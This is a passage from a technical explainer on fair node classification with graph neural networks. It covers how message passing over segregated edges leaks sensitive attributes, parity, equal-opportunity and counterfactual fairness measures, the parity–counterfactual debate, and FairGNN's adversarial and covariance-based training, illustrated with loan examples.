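# Fair node classification with graph neural networks: adversarial debiasing (FairGNN) and counterfactual data augmentation (GEAR)

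## How a graph neural network picks up a sensitive attribute

Graph neural networks (GNNs) are machine-learning models for data whose items are linked, such as people and their friendships, or bank clients and the payments between them. One of their main uses is node classification, in which the model receives a graph, some features of each node (each item in the graph) and the correct labels for a few nodes, and predicts the rest. When the nodes are people, the predictions can favour one race, age group or region over another, even if the model never receives that information. Researchers call such characteristics sensitive attributes, meaning that they should not drive the predictions. Most studies treat the sensitive attribute, written s, as binary (0 or 1).

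*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that financial agencies use GNNs on clients' transaction networks to decide on loan applications, and that the outcomes have included racial disparities in rejection rates. Suppose a bank draws an edge between two clients whenever one has paid the other, and records each client's income, savings and years with the bank. It has a label y for past borrowers, which is 1 if the client repaid and 0 if not, and wants a prediction ŷ for everyone else. An ordinary classifier would use only each applicant's own features. A GNN also uses the features of the people the applicant deals with, which may help if people with similar finances tend to do business together.

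### Message passing

The neighbours enter through message passing, the step in which each node updates its representation from those of its neighbours. A node's representation, h, is the vector of numbers that the network computes for it; at the start it is simply the node's features. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) writes round k of the update for a node v in two parts:

a_v^(k) = AGGREGATE^(k)({h_u^(k−1) : u ∈ N(v)})

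h_v^(k) = COMBINE^(k)(h_v^(k−1), a_v^(k))

N(v) is the set of v's neighbours. AGGREGATE condenses their representations from the previous round into one vector, and COMBINE merges that vector with v's own representation. GNN designs differ mostly in their choice of these two functions. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes how the graph convolutional network (GCN) uses a normalised sum over the neighbours, while the graph attention network (GAT) learns a weight for each neighbour. After the last round, a final layer turns each node's representation into a probability of the positive label. Training adjusts the network's weights until these probabilities fit the known labels.

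*BeMap* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a row-normalised GCN, in which a node's new value is the plain average of its own value and its neighbours'. Suppose three bank clients are connected in a chain, B–A–C, and each has one feature, years with the bank. A has 2, B has 4 and C has 9. In the first round, A averages 2, 4 and 9 and gets 5, while B averages 4 and 2 and gets 3. In the second round, B averages its 3 with A's 5 and gets 4. C's original 9 contributes 1.5 of that 4, although B and C are not directly connected. After k rounds, a node's representation depends on every node within k steps of it. A real GCN also multiplies each average by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function, but information spreads between nodes in the same way.

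### How s gets in when it is not an input

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call deleting s from the features "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective, because other features can often predict s. For example, a client's postcode or employer can be a proxy for race. This problem affects any classifier, with or without a graph.

A GNN can pick up the sensitive attribute s from a graph's edges as well as from node features. People tend to link with people like themselves, a pattern known as homophily, so a node's neighbours are a good guide to its group. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FairSIN*, trace bias in GNNs to features that correlate with s and to edges that make members of a group more similar with each round of message passing. A simple measure of the second source is the intra-group edge share, the fraction of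 edges that join two nodes with the same s. Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, counted edges in Pokec-z, a sample of a Slovak social network in which s is the user's region. They found 842,961 friendships within a region and 39,804 between regions, a share of 95.5%. Given the sizes of the two groups, the share would have been about 54% if friendships had formed without regard to region.

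A small example shows what averaging does on such a graph. Six clients form two groups of three. All clients in a group deal with one another, and a single edge, between R and T, connects the groups. Each client's feature is their savings, in thousands.

| Client | s | Neighbours | Savings | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | Q, R | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 0 | P, R | 7 | 4 |
| R | 0 | P, Q, T | 3 | 5 |
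| T | 1 | U, V, R | 8 | 6 |
| U | 1 | T, V | 4 | 7 |
| V | 1 | T, U | 9 | 7 |

No cut-off on the original savings separates the six clients by group, because Q in group 0 has more than U in group 1. After one round of averaging, a cut-off at 5.5 separates them perfectly, even though the group means have moved closer together, from 3 apart to 2.3. This is because the spread within each group has shrunk even more, so the means are now about 5 standard deviations apart, up from about 1.4. If all six clients dealt with one another, every client's average would be 5.5, and the averages could not be used to tell the groups apart.

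Segregated edges therefore do not always increase bias, and *FMP* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which they do. It assumes a random graph in which each group's features follow a normal distribution, and measures bias by an upper bound on how much the features reveal about s. Averaging multiplies the distance between the group means by a factor r, which is below 1, and divides the variance within each group by roughly ζ, the number of values in each average. Bias grows if r² × ζ exceeds 1, with ζ taken from the less connected group. In the six-client graph, r is 0.78 and every average covers at least three values, so the product is at least 1.8. Dense graphs meet the condition easily if their edges are segregated enough, because each average covers many neighbours. As the edges approach random mixing, r falls towards zero and the condition fails.

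Yang and colleagues reach a compatible result with a different update. They consider a linear rule that predicts s from a node's features with an average margin m in favour of the true group, then add the neighbours' average to the node's own features. If a share p of the neighbours belong to the node's own group, the margin becomes 2p × m, which exceeds m when p is above one half. At Pokec-z's edge share, the margin would nearly double. The margin itself grows here because the update adds the two terms without dividing the sum.

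Simulations can separate the effect of biased features from that of segregated edges. In *EDITS*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021) generated 1,000 nodes, half men and half women, with two features each. In one case the features differed by gender, with means of 1.5 for men and −1.5 for women, and the edges were random. Propagating the features through this graph brought the two distributions closer together. In the other case men and women drew their features from the same distribution, but the edges were segregated, and propagation drove the distributions apart. The men with the highest feature values formed one community, the women with the lowest formed another, and everyone else shared a third. Propagation kept the high-valued men's averages high while mixing lower-valued men with higher-valued women, which raised the men's mean. If the edges had depended only on gender, with identical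 feature distributions, the expected group means would have stayed equal. Segregated edges therefore push the group means apart only when features differ between the groups or between the communities they form.

Graph neural networks appear to pick up sensitive attributes from the edges of real social networks. Lin and colleagues trained two models on Pokec-z without giving either one the sensitive attribute, which was the user's region. One was a GCN and the other was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses each node's features but ignores the edges, so the models differed only in message passing. They then froze each model's first layer and trained a simple classifier to predict region from its output. With the MLP's representations, the classifier put everyone in the larger region, so it had learned almost nothing about individuals. With the GCN's representations, it was far more accurate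 for users whose friends came mostly from the smaller region.

### Measuring the gap between groups

A representation that reveals s does harm only if the predictions come to depend on it. Two measures of that dependence recur throughout the research. The statistical parity gap, written Δ_SP or Δ_DP, is the absolute difference between two groups in the rate of positive predictions:

Δ_SP = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|

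The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, counted only among nodes whose true label is positive:

Δ_EO = |P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1)|

In the loan case, Δ_SP compares approval rates between sensitive groups among all applicants, and Δ_EO compares them only among applicants who would repay. Both are ideally zero. They measure differences between groups, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns whether a prediction would change if people's sensitive attributes had been different.

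| Applicant | s | y (would repay) | ŷ (approved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bank approves three of four applicants in group 0 and two of four in group 1, so Δ_SP is 0.75 − 0.50, or 25 percentage points. Among those who would repay, it approves all three in group 0 but only one of two in group 1, so Δ_EO is 1 − 0.5, or 50 points. In Δ_SP, approving applicant 7, who would default, offsets refusing applicant 6, who would repay. A perfect classifier would also have a Δ_SP of 25 points on these eight people, because three people in group 0 would repay and only two in group 1, but its Δ_EO would be zero.

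In the earlier example of six clients, message passing increases Δ_SP. If the bank approves everyone whose value exceeds 5.5, then on the original savings it approves one of three clients in group 0 and two of three in group 1, so Δ_SP is 33 percentage points. After one round of averaging, it approves nobody in group 0 and everybody in group 1, so Δ_SP is 100 percentage points.

This is in slight tension with a bound that Kariotakis and Konar (2026) prove in *FairProp*. The gap between two groups' average predicted probabilities cannot exceed a ceiling that rises with the distance between the group means and with the spread inside each group. Averaging reduced both in the six-client graph, which should have lowered the ceiling. But the ceiling also scales with the weights of the final layer, which training can enlarge to exploit a clean split. The bound also covers average probabilities,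 whereas the 100 points come from yes-or-no decisions. Tight groups with slightly different means are safe only when the final layer cannot separate them.

### Models with and without the graph

Dai and Wang's comparison motivated much of the later work. They used two samples from the Pokec network, Pokec-z (67,797 users) and Pokec-n (66,569 users), with the user's field of work as the label. Their third dataset was a graph of 403 NBA players linked by their Twitter relationships, with nationality (US or overseas) as s and whether a player's salary was above the median as the label. They trained on the labels of only 500 users in each Pokec sample and 100 NBA players.

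They compared four models: an MLP on the node features; the same MLP with graph embeddings added (MLP-e), meaning vectors that an earlier method, DeepWalk, had learned from the edges; a GCN; and a GAT. They ran each one five times. The averages, in percent for accuracy and percentage points for the gaps, were:

| Dataset | Measure | MLP | MLP-e | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Accuracy | 65.3 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
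| | Δ_SP | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| | Δ_EO | 2.2 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Pokec-n | Accuracy | 63.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| | Δ_SP | 3.3 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| | Δ_EO | 7.1 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| NBA | Accuracy | 63.6 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| | Δ_SP | 6.0 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| | Δ_EO | 6.1 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 15.9 |

On Pokec-z, the GCN was about five points more accurate than the plain MLP, but its Δ_SP was 9.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the MLP. Pokec-n followed the same pattern. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, later found popular benchmarks on which the edges did not improve accuracy. The MLP with graph embeddings does no message passing, yet its fairness gaps on Pokec were also well above the plain MLP's. A model can therefore pick up information about region from the edges even without message passing.

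Part of the rise in Δ_SP could be a by-product of better prediction. If the share of people working in each field differs between the two regions, a more accurate classifier will reproduce more of that difference. Better prediction does not explain the rise in Δ_EO on Pokec-z from 2.2 to 9.1 points, because a perfect classifier has a Δ_EO of zero.

The NBA figures are much weaker evidence. The test set has about 200 players, of whom roughly 50 belong to the smaller nationality group, so changing one prediction in that group moves its positive prediction rate by about two points. That is as large as the difference in Δ_SP between the MLP and the GCN. The NBA graph is also much less segregated than the Pokec graphs: 73% of its edges connect players in the same group, compared with about 61% under random mixing. The rise in Δ_EO, from 6.1 to 17.8 points, is too large to dismiss for the same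 reason, although it is based on even fewer players.

Dai and Wang's remedy, FairGNN, uses adversarial debiasing. It trains a second network to predict s from the node representations, and trains the classifier to predict the labels while making the second network's prediction fail. GEAR, which Ma and colleagues published in 2022, uses counterfactual data augmentation. It generates versions of each node's neighbourhood with changed sensitive attributes, then trains the GNN to give all versions of a node the same representation, so that changing the attributes doesn't change the prediction.

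## Deciding which kind of fairness to aim for

FairGNN aims for equal outcomes across groups, while GEAR aims for predictions that stay the same when sensitive attributes change. A classifier can do well on one criterion and badly on the other, so it makes sense to choose the criterion before the method.

Checking the first kind of fairness, usually called statistical or demographic parity, takes only the predictions and group memberships, which are enough to compute Δ_SP. Checking the second kind, counterfactual fairness, also requires a causal model of what the sensitive attribute s affects.

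### Causal models and counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) bases its definition on Judea Pearl's causal models. A causal model has three parts. V is the set of observed variables, such as s and income. U is a set of unmeasured background variables that nothing in V causes. F is a set of functions, called structural equations, that compute each observed variable from its causes. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a chosen value.

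Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give a small example in which a tax authority predicts fraud from income. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and income I runs from 0 to 1. The assumed equation is

I = 0.5 + 0.2 × N + U_I

where U_I stands for everything else that affects income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. Working out Bob's income as an immigrant takes three steps:

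1. Abduction infers the background variable from the data: U_I = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. Action sets N to 0.
3. Prediction recomputes income from the equation: 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The classifier is counterfactually fair to Bob if it gives an immigrant with an income of 0.7 the same fraud probability as it gives Bob. In general, for a person with features x and sensitive attribute a, Kusner and colleagues require

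P(ŷ_{s←a}(U) = y | X = x, s = a) = P(ŷ_{s←a′}(U) = y | X = x, s = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′. The subscript s←a′ marks an intervention that sets s to a′. The definition uses probabilities because the data may narrow down U without fixing it exactly.

A predictor meets this requirement if it uses only variables that s does not affect, such as U_I. Deleting s from the inputs does not guarantee this, and a fair predictor may need s as an input. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge that race. In a linear version of the example, a regression on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because the race term cancels race's effect on colour and leaves only aggression.

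### Extending the definition to a graph

In a graph, other people's sensitive attributes can also affect a prediction. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, the paper that introduced GEAR, start from a narrower definition in earlier work. It covers the encoder Φ, the part of a GNN that turns node features X and edges A into representations:

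Φ(X with s_i = 0, A)_i = Φ(X with s_i = 1, A)_i

Here node i's own s changes and everything else stays fixed. This condition is weak because any GNN that does not receive s as an input satisfies it automatically. The GCN that picked up users' regions from their friendships on Pokec-z would satisfy it, because region was not one of its inputs.

Ma and colleagues object that the narrow definition leaves out the neighbours' sensitive attributes, and also the effect of s on other features and on edges. A person's race can influence where they live and whom they know. Their own criterion, graph counterfactual fairness, requires for every node i that

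P((Z_i)_{S←s′} | X, A) = P((Z_i)_{S←s″} | X, A)

Z_i is the node's representation, and s′ and s″ are any two assignments of sensitive attributes to all n nodes. The causal model determines the features and edges under each assignment.

Suppose bank client A deals with B and C, and all three are in group 1. Each client's savings, in thousands, equal a background amount, plus 3 if the client is in group 1. The GNN averages the savings of A, B and C, and the bank approves A if the average exceeds 4.5.

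| Change | A's savings | B's savings | C's savings | Average | Decision on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | Approve |
| A's s flips, savings fixed | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | Approve |
| A's s flips, savings respond | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | Approve |
| B's and C's s flip, savings respond | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Refuse |

The narrow definition covers only the second row, and it is satisfied there. Graph counterfactual fairness is violated in the third row, where A's representation changes from 6 to 5. In the fourth row, A loses the loan because of other people's group membership. A fuller example would also let the edges change, since A might have dealt with different clients.

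### Measuring it: δ_CF and R²

Ma and colleagues measure violations with the counterfactual flip rate:

δ_CF = |P((ŷ_i)_{S←s′} | X, A) − P((ŷ_i)_{S←s″} | X, A)|

If the classifier gives each node a definite label, this difference is 1 for a node whose label changes between the two assignments and 0 otherwise, so its average over nodes is the share of labels that flip. A graph of n nodes has 2^n possible assignments, so Ma and colleagues try only three, setting s = 1 for a random 0%, 50% or 100% of nodes, and average the share of flipped labels. On real data, where the true causal model is unknown, they generate the counterfactual graphs from a simple model fitted to the data.

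The flip rate, δ_CF, combines prediction changes in both directions. Valério and colleagues count them separately, as the share of negative predictions that become positive and the share of positive predictions that become negative. A bank would want both numbers, since a δ_CF of 5% could come entirely from refusals that would have been approvals. δ_CF is also zero for a classifier that refuses everyone.

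The second measure, R², needs no causal model. Ma and colleagues average s over each node and its direct neighbours, then fit a linear regression that predicts ŷ from this average. R² is the share of the variation in predictions that the regression explains. It is closer to Δ_SP than to δ_CF because it measures association in the graph as it is, but it also accounts for the groups of a person's neighbours. A low R² does not rule out a nonlinear relationship.

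These measures can disagree sharply. Ma and colleagues generated a graph of 2,000 nodes from a causal model they had written themselves, so they knew the true counterfactuals. These are the averages over ten runs:

| Method | Δ_SP (points) | δ_CF (%) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 6.0 | 10.1 | 0.085 |
| FairGNN | 4.2 | 67.8 | 0.091 |
| GEAR | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.007 |

FairGNN had the smallest parity gap (Δ_SP), but about two thirds of its predicted labels flipped in the counterfactual test (δ_CF), far more than with an ordinary GCN. The differences in Δ_SP mean little because the test set had 400 nodes, and chance alone would produce a gap of about four points. The differences in δ_CF are much too large to be due to chance, but Ma and colleagues designed that test to measure the property GEAR optimises.

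### Parity when every decision depends on s

A classifier can have a Δ_SP of zero even if every decision depends on s. Suppose that half of each group own their homes, that s has no effect on home ownership, and that a bank approves only owners in group 0 and only renters in group 1. Both groups have a 50% approval rate, but changing any applicant's s would reverse the decision.

| Applicant | s | Owns home | Decision | Decision had s been different |
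|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Approve | Refuse |
| 2 | 0 | No | Refuse | Approve |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Refuse | Approve |
| 4 | 1 | No | Approve | Refuse |

The bank approves half of each group, so Δ_SP is zero. If home ownership is unrelated to repayment, the expected Δ_EO is also zero. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Even a randomised experiment that assigned people to groups would find no average effect of s on approval, because the gains and losses cancel. Kusner and colleagues use this kind of case, with half the population favoured and half harmed, to argue that a guarantee about averages is not enough.

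### When counterfactual fairness brings parity with it

Counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity under some conditions. Suppose the causal model is correct, s is independent of the background variables U, and the predictor is a function of U alone, ŷ = g(U). Then U, and therefore g(U), has the same distribution in both groups, so Δ_SP is zero apart from sampling error. In the tax example, a classifier that used only U_I would flag equal shares of locals and immigrants.

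Each of these conditions can fail. If some hidden factor is related to both s and income, U_I will differ between groups. Kusner and colleagues add that the data must determine U exactly. Otherwise, the predictor must use an estimate of U, which may be more precise for one group than for the other. Applying a cut-off to these estimates can then produce unequal approval rates.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claim that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity each imply the other. They first argue that background variables must be independent of s, because a person's inherent merit should not depend on race or gender, and then prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity and define the background variable u as its output. Parity makes u independent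 of s. A new predictor that returns u does not change when s changes, so it is counterfactually fair.

This construction gives the wrong answer for the four applicants above. Let u be 1 for applicants 1 and 4, whom the bank approved, and 0 for the others. Half of each group has u = 1, so u is independent of s, and the rule "approve if u = 1" passes. But u is the bank's decision, which depended on s.

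Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, makes this objection in general form. Silva, one of the four researchers behind the 2017 definition, accepts that parity follows under the conditions above, but argues that the argument for the converse mistakes a calculated quantity for a real cause of people's characteristics.

Silva also shows that we cannot tell from the observed data whether a predictor that satisfies parity is counterfactually fair. Suppose savings are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 4 in group 0 and 6 in group 1, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The bank scores clients by how far their savings are above or below their own group's mean, and approves those with positive scores. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. A client in group 0 with savings of 5 has a score of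 1. The savings this client would have had in group 1 depend on ρ, the correlation between a person's savings as a member of group 0 and as a member of group 1.

| ρ | Client's savings in group 1 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | Approve, as before |
| 0 | Around 6, give or take 1 | Around 0 | Refuse half the time |
| −1 | 5 | −1 | Refuse |

All three values of ρ fit the same data, and no experiment could tell them apart, because nobody ever sees one person's savings in both groups. If ρ is 1, people keep their rank when their group changes, and the bank's scores are counterfactually fair. But this is an assumption about the world that parity does not imply. Even with that assumption, parity does not make every predictor counterfactually fair. In the home-ownership example, the causal model is fully known and parity holds, but every decision still flips when the group changes.

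The dispute is therefore mainly about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider the setting in which they have only a predictor and can build a causal model of their choice. They also cite earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the model. Their theorem is correct for that setting, but a bank cannot use it to determine whether its applicants would have received the same decisions had their sensitive attribute been different, and Silva is right that the title overstates the result. Papers still present the equivalence as established, for example *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025).

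If s has no hidden common causes with the other variables, a counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies parity, so a failure of parity is a sign that the causal model is wrong. Rosenblatt and Witter found such a failure when they tested Kusner and colleagues' methods on data about law students. One method subtracts the average effect of race and sex from grades and test scores and predicts from what is left. It is counterfactually fair under its own causal model, but its predictions clearly differed between groups (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Subtracting averages leaves other differences between groups in place, such as a wider spread of scores.

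How people enter the data matters as well. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out which group measure corresponds to counterfactual fairness in different settings. They assume that s has no hidden common causes with the other variables, that s and the label are related only through the bias in the data, and that no causal effects cancel exactly, which excludes the home-ownership rule. Besides parity, they consider equalized odds, which extends equal opportunity to people with negative labels, and calibration, which requires that equal shares of each group's positive predictions turn out correct. They altered a dataset on income to create three kinds of bias and trained a counterfactually fair predictor on each. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

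| Source of the bias | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| s affects which labels get recorded wrongly | 0.05 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| s and the label affect who enters the data | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| s and the features affect who enters the data | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

The same type of predictor satisfies parity in one setting and misses it by 13 or 14 points in the others. Anthis and Veitch give lending as an example of the third setting, because a bank has data only on people who chose to deal with it, and that choice may depend on both their finances and their group. Such a bank should not expect a counterfactually fair model to have a low Δ_SP.

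### The case for each criterion

The main argument for parity is that it requires few assumptions. Counterfactual fairness depends on structural equations that Kusner and colleagues concede nobody can fully test, even with experiments. Valério and colleagues note that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different causal graphs. The counterfactual itself may also be unclear. Anthis and Veitch ask whether a Black defendant who had been white would also have had white parents, white grandparents and a childhood in a different neighbourhood. Under GEAR's criterion, that question applies to everyone in the network at once.

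In *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) argue against parity on the grounds that group statistics can mislead. They cite Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when the university admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). Within individual departments, the rates did not differ significantly, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

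In a simplified example, one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the first department and everyone else applies to the second, 52 men and 28 women get in. Δ_SP is 24 percentage points, although neither department treats men and women differently.

The Berkeley case is a weaker argument for GEAR than it appears. Bhadane and colleagues show that if no hidden factor links the variables, Kusner and colleagues' main definition implies parity in this case, so the admissions would count as unfair under that definition too. Kusner and colleagues' path-dependent definition, in which someone decides in advance which effects of s are acceptable, avoids the paradox. If the effect of sex on choice of department is acceptable, only a direct effect of sex on admission counts as unfair. Graph counterfactual fairness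 has no such exemption, since it lets every feature and edge respond to s and requires the representation to stay the same. A bank that considered some effects of s legitimate would have to change GEAR's criterion. Even the comparison within departments can mislead if a hidden factor affects both choice of department and admission, an objection that the statistician William Kruskal raised to the original Berkeley analysis.

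The better argument for counterfactual fairness is that group criteria can miss unfair treatment of individuals and can rely on biased labels. Parity doesn't limit how a bank chooses people within a group, so the bank could approve one group on merit and the other by lottery. Δ_EO depends on the labels being right. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records when some neighbourhoods have more police. Equal opportunity would then equalise error rates measured against skewed records. A counterfactual criterion is also closer to how US courts have reasoned. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a disparity between groups was not enough to prove discrimination without evidence that race had played a part.

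Silva describes a problem that remains even with a perfect causal model. Suppose a business owner is more likely to default because customers avoid the business out of prejudice. A counterfactually fair prediction leaves out that extra risk, but the owner still faces it and may end up in debt. Silva argues that lenders and governments should share the cost of failure, which changing the classifier cannot achieve.

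Parity and FairGNN suit the bank if it wants to bring the groups' approval rates closer together, or if nobody can defend a causal model of how s affects income, savings and business ties. Δ_EO is the better target if the repayment labels are reliable and the worry is that the bank refuses good borrowers in one group more often. GEAR suits the bank if it wants no decision to depend on the applicant's group or their contacts' groups, and is willing to state and defend the causal assumptions this requires.

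## Training a classifier with FairGNN, step by step

FairGNN trains three networks together. The classifier is an ordinary GNN that predicts labels. The attribute estimator predicts the sensitive attribute s for people who have not disclosed it. The adversary is trained to predict s from the classifier's node representations, and the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail. The loss also includes a covariance penalty on predictions that rise or fall with s. To use FairGNN, a bank would need its clients' features, the network of payments between them, some repayment labels and the sensitive attribute of at least a few clients. Both the label and s must be binary.

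Dai and Wang tested two versions, FairGCN and FairGAT, which differ in the type of GNN that serves as the classifier.

| Network | Input | Output | Form in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Features and edges | Node representation, then a score for the positive label | GCN or GAT with one hidden layer |
| Attribute estimator | Features and edges | Probability that s = 1 | GCN with one hidden layer |
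| Adversary | The classifier's final node representation | Probability that s = 1 | Linear classifier |

### The classifier

Any GNN that uses message passing can be the classifier. Its final layer turns the representation h_v of node v into a score:

q_v = σ(h_v · w)

The learned weights w determine how much each component of h_v counts, and the sigmoid function σ maps the weighted sum to a score between 0 and 1. The prediction ŷ is 1 if the score exceeds 0.5. Dai and Wang write ŷ for both, but the covariance penalty acts only on the score, so a separate symbol for the score avoids confusion.

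The classifier's own loss is the cross-entropy over V_L, the set of nodes with known labels:

L_C = −(1/|V_L|) Σ [y_v log q_v + (1 − y_v) log(1 − q_v)]

A borrower who repaid contributes 0.22 to this average if the score was 0.8, and 1.61 if it was 0.2. A classifier that scores everyone 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, which is a useful reference for judging the size of the fairness terms.

### Estimating the missing sensitive attributes

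The fairness terms compare groups, so they need a value of s for many nodes, but people often keep this information private. Dai and Wang cite a Pew Research Center report in which only 14% of teenage Facebook users had made their complete profiles public. They therefore gave FairGNN the true s of only 200 of the 67,797 users in Pokec-z (0.3%), 200 users in Pokec-n, and 50 of the 403 nodes in the NBA graph. They drew these nodes separately from the nodes with known labels, so the two sets may contain different people.

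The attribute estimator is a GCN that outputs ŝ_v, the probability that node v has s = 1. Its loss, L_E, is the same cross-entropy as before, but with s in place of the label and averaged over the nodes whose s is known. FairGNN then uses the true s for those nodes and ŝ_v for the rest.

The estimator works with only 200 known values because averaging over friends separates the regions, as it separated the groups in the earlier example of six bank clients. It cannot just copy a friend's region, since fewer than one Pokec-z user in ten has a friend among the 200. Dai and Wang measured the effect of this averaging with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of group 1 above a random member of group 0, where 0.5 is chance. On Pokec-z, the GCN estimator reached 0.80, and an MLP, which ignores the edges, reached 0.69.

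The estimator therefore depends on the same segregation that lets an ordinary GNN pick up s. A graph with more links across groups should help the estimator less, although it also gives the classifier fewer clues about s. The estimator has to be a separate network because it needs representations that reveal s, while the classifier needs representations that hide it.

### The adversary

The adversary receives a node's final representation h and outputs a(h), its probability that the node has s = 1. Its performance enters the loss as

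L_A = E[log a(h) | ŝ = 1] + E[log(1 − a(h)) | ŝ = 0]

Each term is an average over one estimated group. If the adversary assigns probability 0.9 to the correct group for every node, L_A is −0.21. If it always outputs 0.5, L_A is −1.39. Training the adversary raises L_A, and training the classifier lowers it by changing the representations.

Dai and Wang show that if the adversary is always the best possible one, L_A equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the representations of the two estimated groups. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. The classifier therefore hides s best when both estimated groups have the same distribution of representations. Under conditions on the estimator, this also gives statistical parity for the true groups.

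FairGNN's adversary receives the same representations as the classifier's last layer, and the label loss shapes those representations during the adversarial training. In Debias, an earlier method that Dai and Wang compare with FairGNN, the adversary receives only the predicted probability. ALFR, also earlier, uses an adversary to remove information about s from the representations of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and then trains a classifier on them.

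However, the experiments used a linear adversary, which is much weaker than the one in the proof. A linear adversary trained with cross-entropy can do better than a constant guess only if the average representation differs between groups. Suppose the representation is a single number that is always 0 in one group and −3 or 3 with equal probability in the other. Both averages are 0, so the best linear adversary outputs 0.5 for every node, while an adversary with a hidden layer could tell the groups apart perfectly.

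### The covariance penalty

Adversarial training is unstable. Suppose the adversary has learned that a high value in some component of h means group 1. The classifier can make the adversary's predictions wrong by reversing that component, so that a high value means group 0. But h still contains as much information about s as before, and the adversary only has to learn the reversed rule. Training can repeat this cycle without removing the information.

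Dai and Wang added the covariance penalty to make training more stable. It needs no second network and acts on the scores q instead of the representations:

L_R = |Cov(ŝ, q)| = |E[(ŝ − E[ŝ])(q − E[q])]|

They adapted it from earlier work on linear classifiers, which penalised the covariance between s and a person's distance from the decision boundary.

With hard 0-or-1 values of ŝ, the penalty takes a simple form. Let p be the share of nodes in group 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the mean scores of the two groups. The overall mean score is p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀, so

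Cov(ŝ, q) = E[ŝq] − E[ŝ]E[q] = p m₁ − p(p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The penalty is the gap in mean score, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the groups become less equal in size. The same gap of 0.10 costs much less when one group is small:

| Share of the smaller group | p(1 − p) | Penalty for a gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.0250 |
| 35% (Pokec-z) | 0.228 | 0.0228 |
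| 27% (NBA) | 0.195 | 0.0195 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.0048 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

If a bank's minority group makes up 5% of its clients, the covariance weight would need to be nearly five times as large as on Pokec-z to penalize the same gap in mean score equally. The bank could instead divide the penalty by p(1 − p), where p is the minority group's share of clients, so that the penalty equals the gap.

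A gap in mean score is also different from Δ_SP, which compares the shares of people above the cut-off. Suppose the bank approves every score above 0.5:

| Group | Scores | Mean score | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 for everyone | 0.55 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.2 for half, 0.9 for half | 0.55 | 50% |

The covariance is zero, but Δ_SP is 50 percentage points. The covariance can also be nonzero when Δ_SP is zero. If the groups are the same size, with everyone in group 0 scoring 0.51 and everyone in group 1 scoring 0.99, the bank approves everybody, but the covariance is 0.12. The penalty then changes scores without changing any decision.

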